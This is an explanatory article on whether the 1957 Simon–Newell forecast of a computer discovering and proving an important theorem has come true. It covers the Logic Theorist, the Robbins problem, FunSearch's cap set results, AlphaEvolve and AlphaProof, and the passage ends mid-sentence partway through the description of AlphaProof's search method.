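# The 1950s forecasts of machine-made theorems, scored against AI mathematics from 2023 on

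## The 1957 forecast and what would fulfil it

In November 1957 the American researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within a decade a computer would find and prove a new theorem of real importance to mathematics. No computer did so in that time. Later writers have often cited the prediction as an example of the overconfidence of early research on artificial intelligence (AI), a field that Simon and Newell helped to found. The question of whether it has come true has reopened since 2023, because programs built on language models have started to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write prose, computer code and mathematical proofs.

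The 1957 forecast is a single sentence, and some of its terms need defining. A theorem is a mathematical statement that has a proof, which is a chain of logical steps leading to it from accepted premises. A conjecture is a statement that someone suspects is true but nobody has proved. Despite its name, Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, was a conjecture for more than three centuries, until Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. An open problem is a mathematical question with no known answer when work on it begins. Some statements claim only that a certain kind of object exists, and the simplest way to prove one is to produce such an object, which mathematicians call a construction.

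### The speech

Simon gave the speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, at a banquet during the twelfth national meeting of the Operations Research Society of America. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as how to schedule a factory. Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Newell divided his time between Carnegie and the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. They had written the address together. In the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) excused Simon's delivering their joint work with a verse from Genesis, in which the voice is Jacob's but the hands are Esau's.

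Much of the address was about managers. Operations research had done well with problems that could be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure, but it had done much less for the vaguer problems that fill an executive's day. In Simon's example, an executive drafting a sick-leave policy is searching for words and has no quantity to maximise. Simon said computers could now make a start on such problems by heuristic search, which means trying the steps that seem most promising, with no guarantee of finding a solution.

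The predictions came near the end. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints them at length in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). There are four, each with a ten-year limit. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing (this came true in 1997, thirty years late). A computer would write music that critics granted considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or something close to it. The mathematical prediction, second in the original list, is that "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem."

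Simon added that the range of problems machines could handle would grow to match that of the human mind, but he gave no date for this beyond "a visible future". He meant the ten-year predictions as modest stages on the way.

Simon warned that successful programs for heuristic problem solving were "still very few". One had learned to tell a drawn letter O from a letter A, and another designed small electric motors for a manufacturer from the customer's specifications. One machine played a fair game of checkers, several could play rudimentary chess, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music in what Simon believed was the counterpoint of Palestrina. Only one program on the list dealt with theorems, and it was the speakers' own. Apart from that program, the prediction about mathematics rested on Simon's sense of how fast the field was moving.

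### What the Logic Theorist had done

Newell, Simon and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the three-volume work of 1910–1913 in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. The theorems are elementary and come from an early chapter on propositional logic, the logic of "not", "or" and "if … then". Theorem \*2.45, for example, states that if "p or q" is false, then p is false. For each theorem, the program had five axioms, a definition of "if p then q" as "not-p or q", and all the book's earlier theorems. It searched for a chain of steps leading from these to the target theorem.

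Accounts of the program often confuse its separate achievements. Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, sorted some of them out by getting the old code to run again. In 1956 Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students acted out the first version's instructions by hand, without a computer. A version for RAND's JOHNNIAC computer produced the first machine proof in August 1956, fifteen months before the speech. In experiments with this version, reported in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program the first 52 theorems of the chapter in order. It proved 38, which is the widely quoted figure.

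In that experiment, the program could use every earlier theorem in the list whether or not it had proved it, so an early failure did not hinder later proofs. In most of the 14 failures, the machine ran out of time or memory. Its makers knew that its methods could not prove one theorem, \*2.13. When Moews ran a repaired copy of the 1956 program on the same 52 theorems, it proved 40, while a teaching version that another programmer published in 1963 proved about 33. The original count of 38 therefore looks about right for a program of this design. The program as published in 1956 could report that it had found a proof but could not print one, so Moews had to add that function.

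The Logic Theorist's most celebrated proof, of theorem \*2.85, is not among the 38, because the list of 52 stops at \*2.64. The proof was shorter and more direct than the one Whitehead and Russell had printed. Russell wrote to Simon in November 1956 that he was "delighted to know that Principia Mathematica can now be done by machinery". The computer scientist Simon Colton quotes the letter in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, a survey written in 2002 and published in 2007. Colton also reports that Newell, Shaw and Simon sent an article on the proof to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* with the program as a co-author, and he attributes the journal's refusal to the co-author. By another account, the editors objected that a new proof of an elementary theorem was not notable, which would make the refusal an early dispute over what counts as important.

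The Logic Theorist's results fell far short of what Simon and Newell went on to predict. The program showed that a machine could find proofs, and in one case a better proof than two eminent logicians had found. But people had stated the theorems and chosen them for the test, all of them had been in print for over forty years, and a student could have proved most of them. Simon and Newell assumed that within ten years a machine would also discover a theorem that was new and important.

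### What others expected at the time

Few mathematicians agreed. George Boehm (1958), a science writer at *Fortune*, reported that most of them "scoff at the idea" that computers would soon do creative mathematics. His June article, which the magazine's website now titles *This 1958 Fortune article introduced the world to John Nash*, contains two forecasts of very different strength. Boehm himself thought it possible that a computer "someday will discover and prove a brand-new mathematical theorem". This forecast omits the deadline and the word "important", and it can hardly fail because it says only "someday". He also reported Newell and Simon's ten-year guess, which required a theorem that "never occurred to any human mathematician". That condition is stricter than anything in the speech. Boehm may have got the phrase from Newell and Simon or may have been paraphrasing freely.

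There was also a theoretical reason for doubt. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing had proved that no mechanical procedure can decide every mathematical question. He did not take this to mean that machines would be poor mathematicians. In 1950 he wrote that he hoped they would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but he gave no date. In the same paper he made a fifty-year forecast only for a machine that could often pass for a person in five minutes of conversation.

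The logician Hao Wang thought Turing's kind of limit mattered little in practice. Wang argued in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) that nobody sets out to settle every question, and that no ordinary theorem of number theory had yet turned out to be unprovable from the usual axioms. His optimism was supported by a program he wrote in the summer of 1958 at IBM's research laboratory in Poughkeepsie. It proved more than 200 theorems from the first five chapters of *Principia*, including all 52 that Newell, Shaw and Simon had used. The run took about 37 minutes, mostly for input and output. Wang's program proved \*2.45 in about three seconds, compared with 12 minutes for the Logic Theorist. It also took six seconds to prove \*2.31, which the Logic Theorist had given up on after 23 minutes. Wang conceded that the comparison was unfair because his method was quite different.

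Wang's expectations were more careful than Simon's. He expected machines to become useful first for filling in and checking the details of proofs that people had already sketched, and then, "in the not too remote future", to prove "difficult new theorems". He thought the hardest task to mechanise would be choosing which theorems were worth proving, and he had tried it. A second program of his formed propositions from basic symbols and kept those that were true and not trivial. In an hour it formed and tested about 14,000 propositions and stored roughly 1,000 as theorems. Wang called the result disappointing because the program's test for triviality was so crude that it discarded far too few.

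By 1960 someone in the field had already separated proving from discovering, which Simon and Newell had put into one sentence. Proving was advancing quickly, but discovering anything important in more advanced parts of mathematics was a problem of "a different order".

### Five conditions

The forecast sets five conditions. A machine must discover the theorem and prove it within ten years, and the theorem must be new and important. The same theorem must meet all five.

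Retellings have changed the forecast's conditions. Boehm made them stricter, as described above. Colton quotes the forecast without the word "new", although his survey treats novelty as part of what makes something a discovery. Looser versions require only new theorems proved by machine, and by that wording the forecast had come true well before 2000. Even in the original wording, each condition has a strict and a lenient reading, and for each there is a real case that meets only the lenient one.

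| Condition | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Case on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Nobody knew before that the statement was true | A new proof of a known theorem is enough | The shorter proof of \*2.85 (1956) |
| Proved | The machine produces the whole proof, in a form that others can check step by step | The machine carries out an essential part of a proof that people designed | The four colour theorem (1976) |
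| Discovered | The machine finds the statement as well as the proof | The machine finds the answer to a question that people asked | The Robbins problem (1996) |
| Important | Mathematicians generally regard the theorem as important | Specialists in its own field find it interesting | Single axioms for groups (1990s) |
| Within ten years | By 14 November 1967 | At some later date | The chess championship (1997) |

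In the forecast, **"new"** describes the theorem, so the natural reading is the strict one, which excludes new proofs of known theorems. The Logic Theorist's proof of \*2.85 does not qualify, because Whitehead and Russell had already published the theorem. A more lenient reading would count it, and there is some support for that, since mathematicians do publish shorter proofs of known results and Colton counts them as discoveries.

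The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that touching regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to about 1,500 configurations and had a computer check them all, which took some 1,200 hours. Some mathematicians disliked the result because no human could verify it directly. On a strict reading of "proved", the machine did not prove the theorem, because the plan of the proof was human and the computer carried out a huge calculation within it.

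Both readings rule out mere testing. Boehm describes how D. H. Lehmer and H. S. Vandiver used a computer in the 1950s to look for exceptions to Fermat's Last Theorem, covering every prime exponent up to 4,000. They found none, but as Boehm noted, this proved nothing about larger exponents. Constructing an object, however, can satisfy even the strict reading, provided the theorem is that such an object exists. In the 1990s a program called FINDER, used alongside two others, produced a multiplication table of size 12 with certain special properties. Nobody had known whether such a table existed. The table itself is the proof, since anyone can check that it has the properties.

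For longer arguments, the best guarantee of correctness is a formal proof, written so that a computer can check every step. Wang's machine proof of \*2.45 is a short example. It starts from the claim that "not (P or Q)" implies "not P". One rule moves a negated formula to the other side of the implication and removes its "not". Applying this rule twice leaves the claim that P implies "P or Q". Another rule splits "P or Q" into its two parts, and the program stops there because P is now on both sides. No step requires judgement. Formal proofs of serious mathematics run to many thousands of such steps, and today people and AI systems commonly write them in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before.

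**Discovered.** Most of the later argument depends on this condition. The Robbins problem asks whether every algebra that obeys three particular laws must be a Boolean algebra, the kind that describes "and", "or" and "not". The mathematician Herbert Robbins conjectured that it must. By Colton's account, mathematicians and logicians failed to settle the question for more than sixty years. In 1996 EQP, a theorem-proving program developed by William McCune and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory, settled it after a search of about eight days. People had helped prepare the problem. A researcher named Winker, working partly by hand and partly with automated tools, had earlier found two simpler conditions that would each be enough to give the result, and EQP proved that Robbins's algebras meet the second.

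EQP found an argument that no human had found, but the statement came from Robbins, and people decided to work on it. Simon's own usage gives some support to the view that the machine discovered the theorem, since he told the audience in Pittsburgh that the Logic Theorist could "discover proofs for mathematical theorems", and everybody knew that the theorems were Whitehead and Russell's. But the forecast was that a machine would discover *and* prove a theorem, and "prove" would be redundant if discovering a theorem meant only finding its proof. Boehm's version, which refers to a theorem that had occurred to no human being, also suggests that the machine must come up with the theorem itself.

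The strict reading seems closer to the text, but many famous mathematicians would fail it. Wiles, for example, proved Fermat's Last Theorem but did not think it up. A fair score has to include both readings. It also helps to consider the machine's autonomy, meaning the share of the work it did without human steering, from choosing the problem to finding the idea to writing and checking the proof. EQP had high autonomy in writing and checking the proof and almost none in choosing the problem.

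There is no agreed test for whether a theorem is **important**. Colton says a result can be important because it is useful in its own field, because many other results depend on it, or because it connects areas that had seemed unrelated. Wang suggested that a machine could call a theorem "deep" if it has a short statement but only long proofs. He also admitted that it is hard to find a mechanical rule for predicting which theorems will be important when the only record is of what mathematicians have valued in the past.

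The case in the table shows the difficulty. A group is one of the basic structures of algebra, a set with a multiplication and an inverse (written ′ below) that obey a few standard laws. In the early 1990s McCune used a program called Otter to look for one equation that could replace all of those laws. The method was to generate candidate formulas exhaustively and have Otter prove that one of them was equivalent to the usual axioms. One that worked is

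x·(y·(((z·z′)·(u·y)′)·x))′ = u.

This equation holds in every group, because the left side cancels down to u. More surprisingly, any system that obeys this one equation is a group. Another mathematician, Kenneth Kunen, later proved that no smaller single axiom exists. The machine produced both the statement and the proof, so the result does well on the first three conditions. It interested specialists but did not change how mathematicians at large think about groups, so it fails on the strict reading of "important".

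**Within ten years.** Counted from the speech, the deadline was November 1967. Colton counts from publication and gets 1968, but the outcome is the same. On the lenient reading, the forecast is fulfilled if the event has happened at all, even after the deadline. People usually judge Simon's chess forecast this way when they say he was right. The fulfilment date is the date on which a theorem first met the other four conditions, on a stated reading of them. The waiting time is the time from November 1957 to that date, and the lag is the time from November 1967 to that date.

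### Colton's verdict of 2002

Colton's survey is the most thorough attempt to score the forecast before language models arrived. It covers algebra software, theorem provers, searches for examples, databases, and programs that invent concepts. Colton concluded that no computer had yet both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians would call important.

Colton instead found the two halves of the achievement in separate programs. Theorem provers had proved important theorems, most notably the Robbins result, but people had supplied the statements. Other programs were good at proposing statements but could not prove them. The most successful was Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s for graph theory, the study of networks of points and connecting lines. Graffiti works with numbers that describe a graph, such as the fewest colours needed to give linked points different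 colours, or the largest number of lines that meet at one point. It proposes that one sum of such numbers never exceeds another, tests the proposal against a stored collection of graphs, and discards what looks trivial. Fajtlowicz sent other mathematicians the remaining conjectures that he could not easily prove himself. More than sixty papers had examined Graffiti's conjectures by the time Colton wrote. Some of the conjectures were false. For example, a counterexample disproved Conjecture 18, which related the number of colours and the radius of a graph to its most heavily connected points.

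A handful of results did pass both tests, and Colton acknowledged them. They include the single axioms for groups, some new theorems of plane geometry, and some properties of quasigroups, which satisfy weaker conditions than groups. Colton's program HR contributed to the quasigroup results by forming conjectures from examples and passing them to Otter for proof. He did not consider any of these results important by the mathematical community's standards, though he allowed that some might come to seem so.

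The verdict depends on reading "discover" strictly. Colton himself calls the Robbins theorem important. Anyone who agrees, and who accepts a machine's answer to a question that people posed, can say the forecast was fulfilled in 1996, about 39 years after it was made and 29 years after its deadline. That date is earlier than any of the systems that have revived interest in the forecast. However, Winker's preparatory work leaves some doubt about whether EQP supplied the whole proof.

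Colton thought the full prediction had failed mainly because it tacitly assumed that the computer would act on its own. In practice, a mathematician usually had at least a rough idea of the result before using the computer. Researchers had also put far more effort into programs that prove theorems than into programs that suggest interesting ones, and most projects of the second kind had been one-person efforts that nobody continued. Many mathematicians told Colton that they already had all the computer tools they wanted. R. Padmanabhan, one of the few who regularly relied on a theorem prover, never ran it himself. He sent his problems to McCune, who adjusted the settings and emailed back the proofs. Colton hoped that Simon and Newell would soon be vindicated, but he thought that without more interest from mathematicians, a computer was unlikely to produce an important theorem of its own in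 the near future.

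## A new result: FunSearch and the cap sets

In December 2023, more than twenty years after Colton's verdict, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that a system built around a language model had improved on the best known answers to a famous problem in pure mathematics. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, named the system FunSearch because it searches for a function, a small piece of computer code, that builds a good answer. Its results bear most directly on the condition "new". They also raise the question of whether producing an object counts as proving a theorem, which the 1957 forecast leaves open.

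### The cap set problem

A vector here is a list of numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and its dimension is the length of the list. Adding vectors modulo 3 means adding them entry by entry and keeping only the remainder after dividing each sum by 3. A cap set is a set of vectors in which no three different members sum to zero modulo 3. The cap set problem is to find the largest number of vectors such a set can contain in each dimension.

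Dimension 2 has nine vectors, and four of them, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), form a cap set. Any three of these sum to (2,2), (2,1), (1,2) or (1,1), none of which is zero modulo 3. No fifth vector can be added. For example, (2,2) would complete the triple (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), which sums to (3,3), or zero modulo 3. On a three-by-three grid, three vectors sum to zero exactly when they lie on a line, if a line that runs off one edge can continue from the opposite edge. A cap set is therefore a set of points with no three on a line.

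The card game SET involves the cap set problem in dimension 4. Elsholtz, Führer and colleagues point out in *Maximal line-free sets in F_p^n* (April 2024) that each card corresponds to a vector with four entries, and that players are in effect checking whether the cards on the table form a cap set. At most 20 cards can be on the table without a valid triple.

The largest cap sets in dimensions 1 to 6 have 2, 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112 vectors. Nobody knows the maximum in any higher dimension. Trying every possibility is hopeless, since Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of candidates in dimension 8 at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰. The mathematician Terence Tao once called the problem "perhaps my favourite open question". Unusually, mathematicians have no shared guess about the answer.

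### How FunSearch works

The language model in FunSearch writes a short piece of code, and running that code produces the cap set.

People first give FunSearch an evaluator and a skeleton. The evaluator runs a candidate program and returns a score, which for cap sets is the number of vectors in the set. The skeleton is a fixed program that builds a cap set greedily. It starts with an empty set, takes the vectors in order of priority, and adds each one unless it would complete a triple that sums to zero. Any order produces a cap set, but the set's size depends heavily on the order. FunSearch changes only the priority function, which sets the order by giving each vector a number.

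The first priority function can give every vector the same number. If the skeleton then takes the vectors in numerical order, it accepts every vector made only of 0s and 1s. It rejects every vector that contains a 2, because changing the 2s to 0s gives one vector it has already accepted, changing them to 1s gives another, and the three sum to zero. The result is a cap set of 2ⁿ vectors in dimension n. This is the largest possible size in dimension 2, but in dimension 8 it is 256, about half of the 496 that mathematicians had reached before FunSearch.

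From there the system improves the function in a loop. It picks two earlier priority functions from its store, favouring high scores and short code. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, and adds the first line of an empty function labelled version 2. The language model writes the rest of version 2, and the evaluator runs it. If the new function crashes, takes too long or gives invalid output, FunSearch discards it. Otherwise FunSearch stores the function with its score and may use it in a later prompt. Showing the model two programs instead of one lets it pick up patterns they share, while a third or fourth adds little.

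A search like this can get stuck on a mediocre idea and produce only small variations of it. FunSearch therefore keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. Every four hours it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with a single good program from a surviving island.

The language model was Codey, a Google model for writing code, and the researchers gave it no extra training on cap sets. They chose it for speed over quality because each result took about a million samples. They thought the model "does not use much context about the problem" and is best seen as a source of varied, working programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

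### A larger cap set in dimension 8

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in dimension 8, sixteen more than the previous best. Only four of 140 runs reached 512. The earlier record came from an intricate combination of smaller cap sets, whereas FunSearch built its set from scratch, without being told how to combine smaller ones.

The researchers could read the output because it was a program. It set a vector's priority partly by whether the vector had the same entry at matching positions counted from each end. The researchers simplified the code by hand to get an explicit description of the 512 vectors, which resemble the known 112-vector cap set in dimension 6.

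This result meets the condition "new" in its strict sense. Before 2023 nobody knew that dimension 8 had a cap set of 512 vectors. Language models sometimes reproduce text from their training data, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that a model cannot have copied an answer better than any on record. Machines had met this condition before, with the multiplication table that FINDER helped to find and McCune's single axioms for groups. FunSearch met it on a much better-known problem, using a model not built for mathematics.

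FunSearch did not always beat the record. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports trials on the Shannon capacity, which measures how much information a channel can carry without error when it sometimes confuses neighbouring symbols. For symbols arranged in a ring, the task is to find a large set of code words that the channel cannot confuse with one another. FunSearch only matched the best known results for rings of seven and nine symbols. For a ring of eleven, it raised the record for words of length four from 748 to 754.

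### The growth rate and the admissible sets

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension than about their size in any one dimension. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in dimension n, the capacity C is the number that cₙ^(1/n) approaches as n increases. Roughly speaking, each extra dimension multiplies the size of the largest cap set by C.

Any single cap set gives a lower bound on C. Joining each vector in one cap set end to end with each vector in another produces a cap set in the combined dimension, and its size is the product of the two sizes. The four vectors in dimension 2 therefore give 16 in dimension 4, 64 in dimension 6, and so on, which shows that C is at least 4^(1/2), or 2. The same calculation for FunSearch's set gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.181. This did not improve the known lower bound, because the 112 vectors in dimension 6 already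 give 2.195, and Tyrrell (2023), in *New lower bounds for cap sets*, had reached 2.2180 by another method.

That route uses admissible sets, which are blueprints for cap sets in dimensions too high for anyone to list the vectors. An admissible set consists of patterns, each a string of n symbols chosen from 0, 1 and 2. Every pattern has the same number w of non-zero symbols, and no two patterns have them in exactly the same places. Any three patterns must also have a position where their symbols are 0, 0 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2, or 0, 1 and 2, in some order. Each symbol stands for a small collection of vectors, and replacing the symbols with vectors from their collections produces the large cap set.

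A small example with the patterns 100, 010 and 001 shows why this works. The symbol 0 stands for the number 0, and the symbol 1 stands for either 1 or 2. This gives six vectors: (1,0,0), (2,0,0) and the four others with a single non-zero entry. Three vectors from three different patterns cannot sum to zero, because in the first position two of them have 0 and the third does not. If two vectors share a pattern, the third has a non-zero entry where they both have 0, so the sum is again not zero. The six vectors are therefore a cap set. Six is well short of the nine possible in dimension 3, but with larger collections and longer patterns the method gave the best bounds known in 2023.

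For this task the researchers replaced the cap set skeleton with one that builds admissible sets, and again started from a trivial priority function. FunSearch found a complete admissible set with n = 12 and w = 7, which contains one pattern for each of the 792 ways to place seven non-zero symbols in twelve positions. This raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated the twelve positions as four groups of three. They checked the admissible set and found that rotating the three positions within any group left the whole set unchanged. According to the supplement, fewer than one per cent of the complete sets of this size have this symmetry, yet all three of the runs that found a complete set found a symmetric one. The researchers rewrote the task so that FunSearch looked only for symmetric sets, which made the search space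 far smaller and let it search for longer patterns. A complete set of 3,003 patterns with n = 15 and w = 10 gave a bound of 2.2194, and an incomplete set of 237,984 patterns with n = 24 and w = 17 gave 2.2202.

FunSearch added 0.0004 to the bound before anyone noticed the symmetry and another 0.0018 afterwards. Its program contained the clue, but a person had to read the program, recognise the clue and change the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the method as one "with both human and search consistently in the loop". The 2.2202 bound therefore ranks well below the 512-vector set for autonomy, since FunSearch found the priority function for that set without such help.

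A change in the third decimal place of the growth rate compounds with every dimension. In dimension 1,000, raising the rate from 2.2180 to 2.2202 multiplies the result by about 2.7. The public table *The cap set constant* shows how slowly the lower bound had risen before FunSearch, to 2.1146 in 1970, 2.2101 in 1994, 2.2173 in 2004 and then Tyrrell's 2.2180. FunSearch's step was the largest since 2004, but its bound is still far below the best upper bound on the capacity, about 2.755. Jordan Ellenberg, who proved that upper bound with Dion Gijswijt, is also one of FunSearch's authors.

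### The bound after FunSearch

Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, also combined a language model with an evolutionary search. They matched FunSearch's sets of 3,003 and 237,984 patterns, then found an incomplete admissible set of 1,270,863 patterns of length 27. This gave 2.2203, which they presented as a new lower bound. But Elsholtz and colleagues had reported in April 2024 that the mathematician Eric Naslund had announced a bound of 2.2208 in a manuscript. If the manuscript is right, FunSearch's bound was the best for less than four months, and 2.2203 was already below the best bound when *X-evolve* reported it.

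Two larger steps followed in 2026. Naslund announced a lower bound of 2.22175 on 8 September. In November ZeHua Lu, an independent researcher, proved in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) that the capacity exceeds 2.2292. This improved on FunSearch's bound by 0.0090, about four times what FunSearch had added to Tyrrell's.

Lu's method drops the requirement in older admissible-set constructions that the collections used to fill their patterns must themselves be cap sets, which limits how many vectors the collections can hold. Lu marks each position with one of two colours and chooses the collections so that two vectors of the first colour and one of the second can never sum to zero. This allows the collections to contain triples that sum to zero. Each level of the recursive construction adds 1,000 dimensions, and a program confirms the final bound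 in exact whole-number arithmetic.

AI had at least an indirect part in this. Lu makes the collections by starting from FunSearch's 512 vectors and deleting the first entry of each. In 160 cases two of the shortened vectors coincide, and Lu builds everything else from these 160 vectors. Lu does not say in the paper whether AI was used for the argument itself. Lu also cites Naslund's September announcement but does not describe the method behind it, so it is unclear whether AI contributed to that bound.

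| Lower bound on the capacity | Date | Source | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2180 | 2023 | Tyrrell | No language model; conventional solvers built the admissible sets |
| 2.2202 | December 2023 | Romera-Paredes and colleagues | A language model wrote the programs; people noticed the symmetry |
| 2.2208 | By April 2024 | Naslund, in a manuscript | Unclear |
| 2.2203 | August 2025 | *X-evolve* | A language model in an evolutionary search |
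| 2.22175 | September 2026 | Naslund, announcement | Unclear |
| 2.2292 | November 2026 | Lu | Builds on FunSearch's 512 vectors; otherwise unclear |

### Whether a construction is a theorem

Like the multiplication table of the 1990s, FunSearch's list of 512 vectors proves by example that such an object exists. For each of the 130,816 pairs in the list, a computer checks that the only third vector that would bring the sum to zero is not in the list. The whole check takes moments.

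Mathematicians do publish such statements as theorems. Lu's bound is a theorem whose proof is a construction. Elsholtz and colleagues study sets that avoid complete lines when the arithmetic is modulo some other prime, and one of their theorems states in part that a set of 225 points exists in dimension 3 modulo 7. The status of a set found only by computer search is less certain. In the same paper, they report a 70-point set modulo 5 found this way, but they show it as a picture in the appendix and do not state it as a theorem. They do state as a theorem the harder result that no set of 74 points exists. Unlike the 225-point set, the 70-point set does not come from a general argument about a family of primes, and perhaps that is why it has no theorem.

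This looks like a judgement about interest, which the forecast covers in a separate condition. Logically, both sets prove existence statements, and so does FunSearch's 512-vector set. It therefore meets even the strict reading of "proved".

The bound of 2.2202 on the capacity satisfies only the lenient reading, as the four colour theorem does. FunSearch produced the admissible set, but people had already proved the theorem that turns such a set into a bound on the capacity. Mathematicians find this bound the more interesting of the two results, but it has the weaker claim to be the machine's own proof.

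Constructions also give only lower bounds. A set of 512 vectors shows that the maximum in dimension 8 is at least 512, but proving that it is at most 512 would take an argument about all possible sets, like the one Ellenberg and Gijswijt used for their upper bound. Lu cites a 2026 result of Hametner and Tyrrell that the growth rate of any particular cap set can be exceeded in some higher dimension, so no finite example reaches the capacity.

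Romera-Paredes and colleagues acknowledged that generating proofs of theorems "falls outside this scope", because FunSearch needs a score that rises gradually as candidates improve. A cap set of 500 vectors scores higher than one of 490, but an unfinished proof has no comparable score, since a checker can show only that it is not yet a proof. Google DeepMind built a different system, AlphaProof, to generate proofs.

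### The brute-force objection

FunSearch sampled a million programs, a tiny number next to the 3¹⁶⁰⁰ candidate sets. The common complaint that the computer simply tried a vast number of possibilities until one worked is therefore wrong here. Brute force did badly on the same problems. In a test described in the supplement, the researchers split the search for admissible sets into 1,024 parts and ran a leading conventional solver on each for at least 50 hours. Without extra guidance, the solver completed only the smallest case, n = 9. With constraints that Tyrrell had worked out by hand, it reached n = 11. FunSearch reached n = 12 unaided and n = 15 with the symmetry.

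The researchers also tested a milder version of the complaint, that FunSearch searches cleverly but random changes to the code would have done as well as the language model. They replaced the model with a program that inserted, deleted and altered operations at random, and tuned it so that it could in principle write some of FunSearch's best programs. On the n = 15 problem, the language model found all 3,003 patterns in two of five runs, within about 2.5 million programs. Random changes were still at least 240 patterns short after more than 50 million programs. A second language model, StarCoder, never found the complete set but came close enough to beat Tyrrell's bound.

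The critics have a point about where the ideas came from. Random changes did better than the researchers had expected, which they took as a sign of how much the skeleton and the evolutionary loop contribute. When they removed the skeleton, or asked the model for programs without feeding the best ones back, the results got much worse. The people who wrote the skeleton had already chosen a greedy procedure, and the model filled in the one rule they could not work out themselves. If every run for the 512-vector set used a million samples, each success took about 35 million samples, nearly all of them worthless.

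None of this disqualifies the result under the 1957 forecast, which doesn't specify a method. FunSearch is a form of heuristic search, the method Simon was promoting in the speech. EQP also settled the Robbins problem by searching, and few people now object to its proof for that reason. The objection is stronger against the claim that the machine *discovered* something, since people chose the problem, the form of the answer and the measure of success.

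### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced a successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. It keeps the loop of writing, scoring and selecting programs but loosens most of FunSearch's restrictions. FunSearch evolves one short Python function, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files, hundreds of lines long, in any programming language, and can optimize for several scores at once. It uses Google's stronger Gemini models and needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch needed about a million. Its evaluator can also run for hours on many machines, so AlphaEvolve can work on problems whose answers are slow to check.

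AlphaEvolve's developers tried it on more than 50 open problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and found a better one in about a fifth. One improvement concerned the kissing number, the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. In dimension 11, AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound from 592 to 593 by finding a construction, the same kind of result as FunSearch's. Later in 2025, Terence Tao, Adam Zsolt Wagner and two colleagues tested the system on 67 problems, and it again matched the known answer more often than it found a better one.

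A system may match a known answer because that answer is the best possible, or because its search stopped where earlier mathematicians did. Elsholtz and Roth (2026), in *A tower of reducible sets and new lower bounds*, describe a clear case of the second. They study sets with no three evenly spaced points, which in arithmetic modulo 3 are the same as cap sets. One way to build such sets modulo larger numbers starts from a region in a square whose opposite edges join up. For any finite selection of the region's points, it must be possible to remove the points one by one without ever removing one that lies midway between two of those still left. A larger region gives a better lower bound.

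The best region known in 2025 covered 7/24 of the square, or about 0.2917. Wagner wrote that November that this was the first problem he had tried on AlphaEvolve, and that it had produced many regions with about that area but none larger. A year later Elsholtz and Roth, with help from Anthropic's general-purpose language model Claude, found a region of area 0.2943. They also proved that no region can exceed 0.4, so larger ones may exist. Their main result is a rule, which they can apply repeatedly, for turning a region in one dimension into a proportionally better one in the next. The rule needed a proof that it always works, which AlphaEvolve's method of scoring one object at a time does not supply.

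## A machine proof: AlphaProof and the Olympiad problems

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve can prove a statement only when an example is enough to prove it. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, writes general arguments as formal proofs in Lean. It solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. Two years later, other AI systems earned full marks.

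### How AlphaProof finds a proof

People usually build a Lean proof from tactics, short commands that each carry out one step. After every tactic, Lean displays the proof state, which consists of the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The proof state is the board position, a tactic is a move, and the player wins when no goals are left.

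They illustrate a single move with Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. It is enough to show that for any whole number n there is a prime larger than n. At the start, the proof state contains the number n and this goal. The move is

`let p := minFac (n! + 1)`

Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and minFac gives the smallest factor greater than 1. If n is 4, then n! + 1 is 25 and p is 5. The goal has not changed, but the proof state now contains p, the prime Euclid needs. It is prime because any smaller factor of p greater than 1 would also be a smaller factor of n! + 1. It is larger than n because otherwise it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore 1. Both arguments are routine. The hard part is thinking of p, since no factorial appears in the goal.

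AlphaProof's proof network is a language model with 3 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). It reads the proof state as text, suggests tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. A search program then tries the tactics in Lean and discards any that Lean rejects. Each remaining tactic leads to a new proof state, from which the search can branch again.

The search method comes from AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. At each proof state, it follows the tactic with the highest value of

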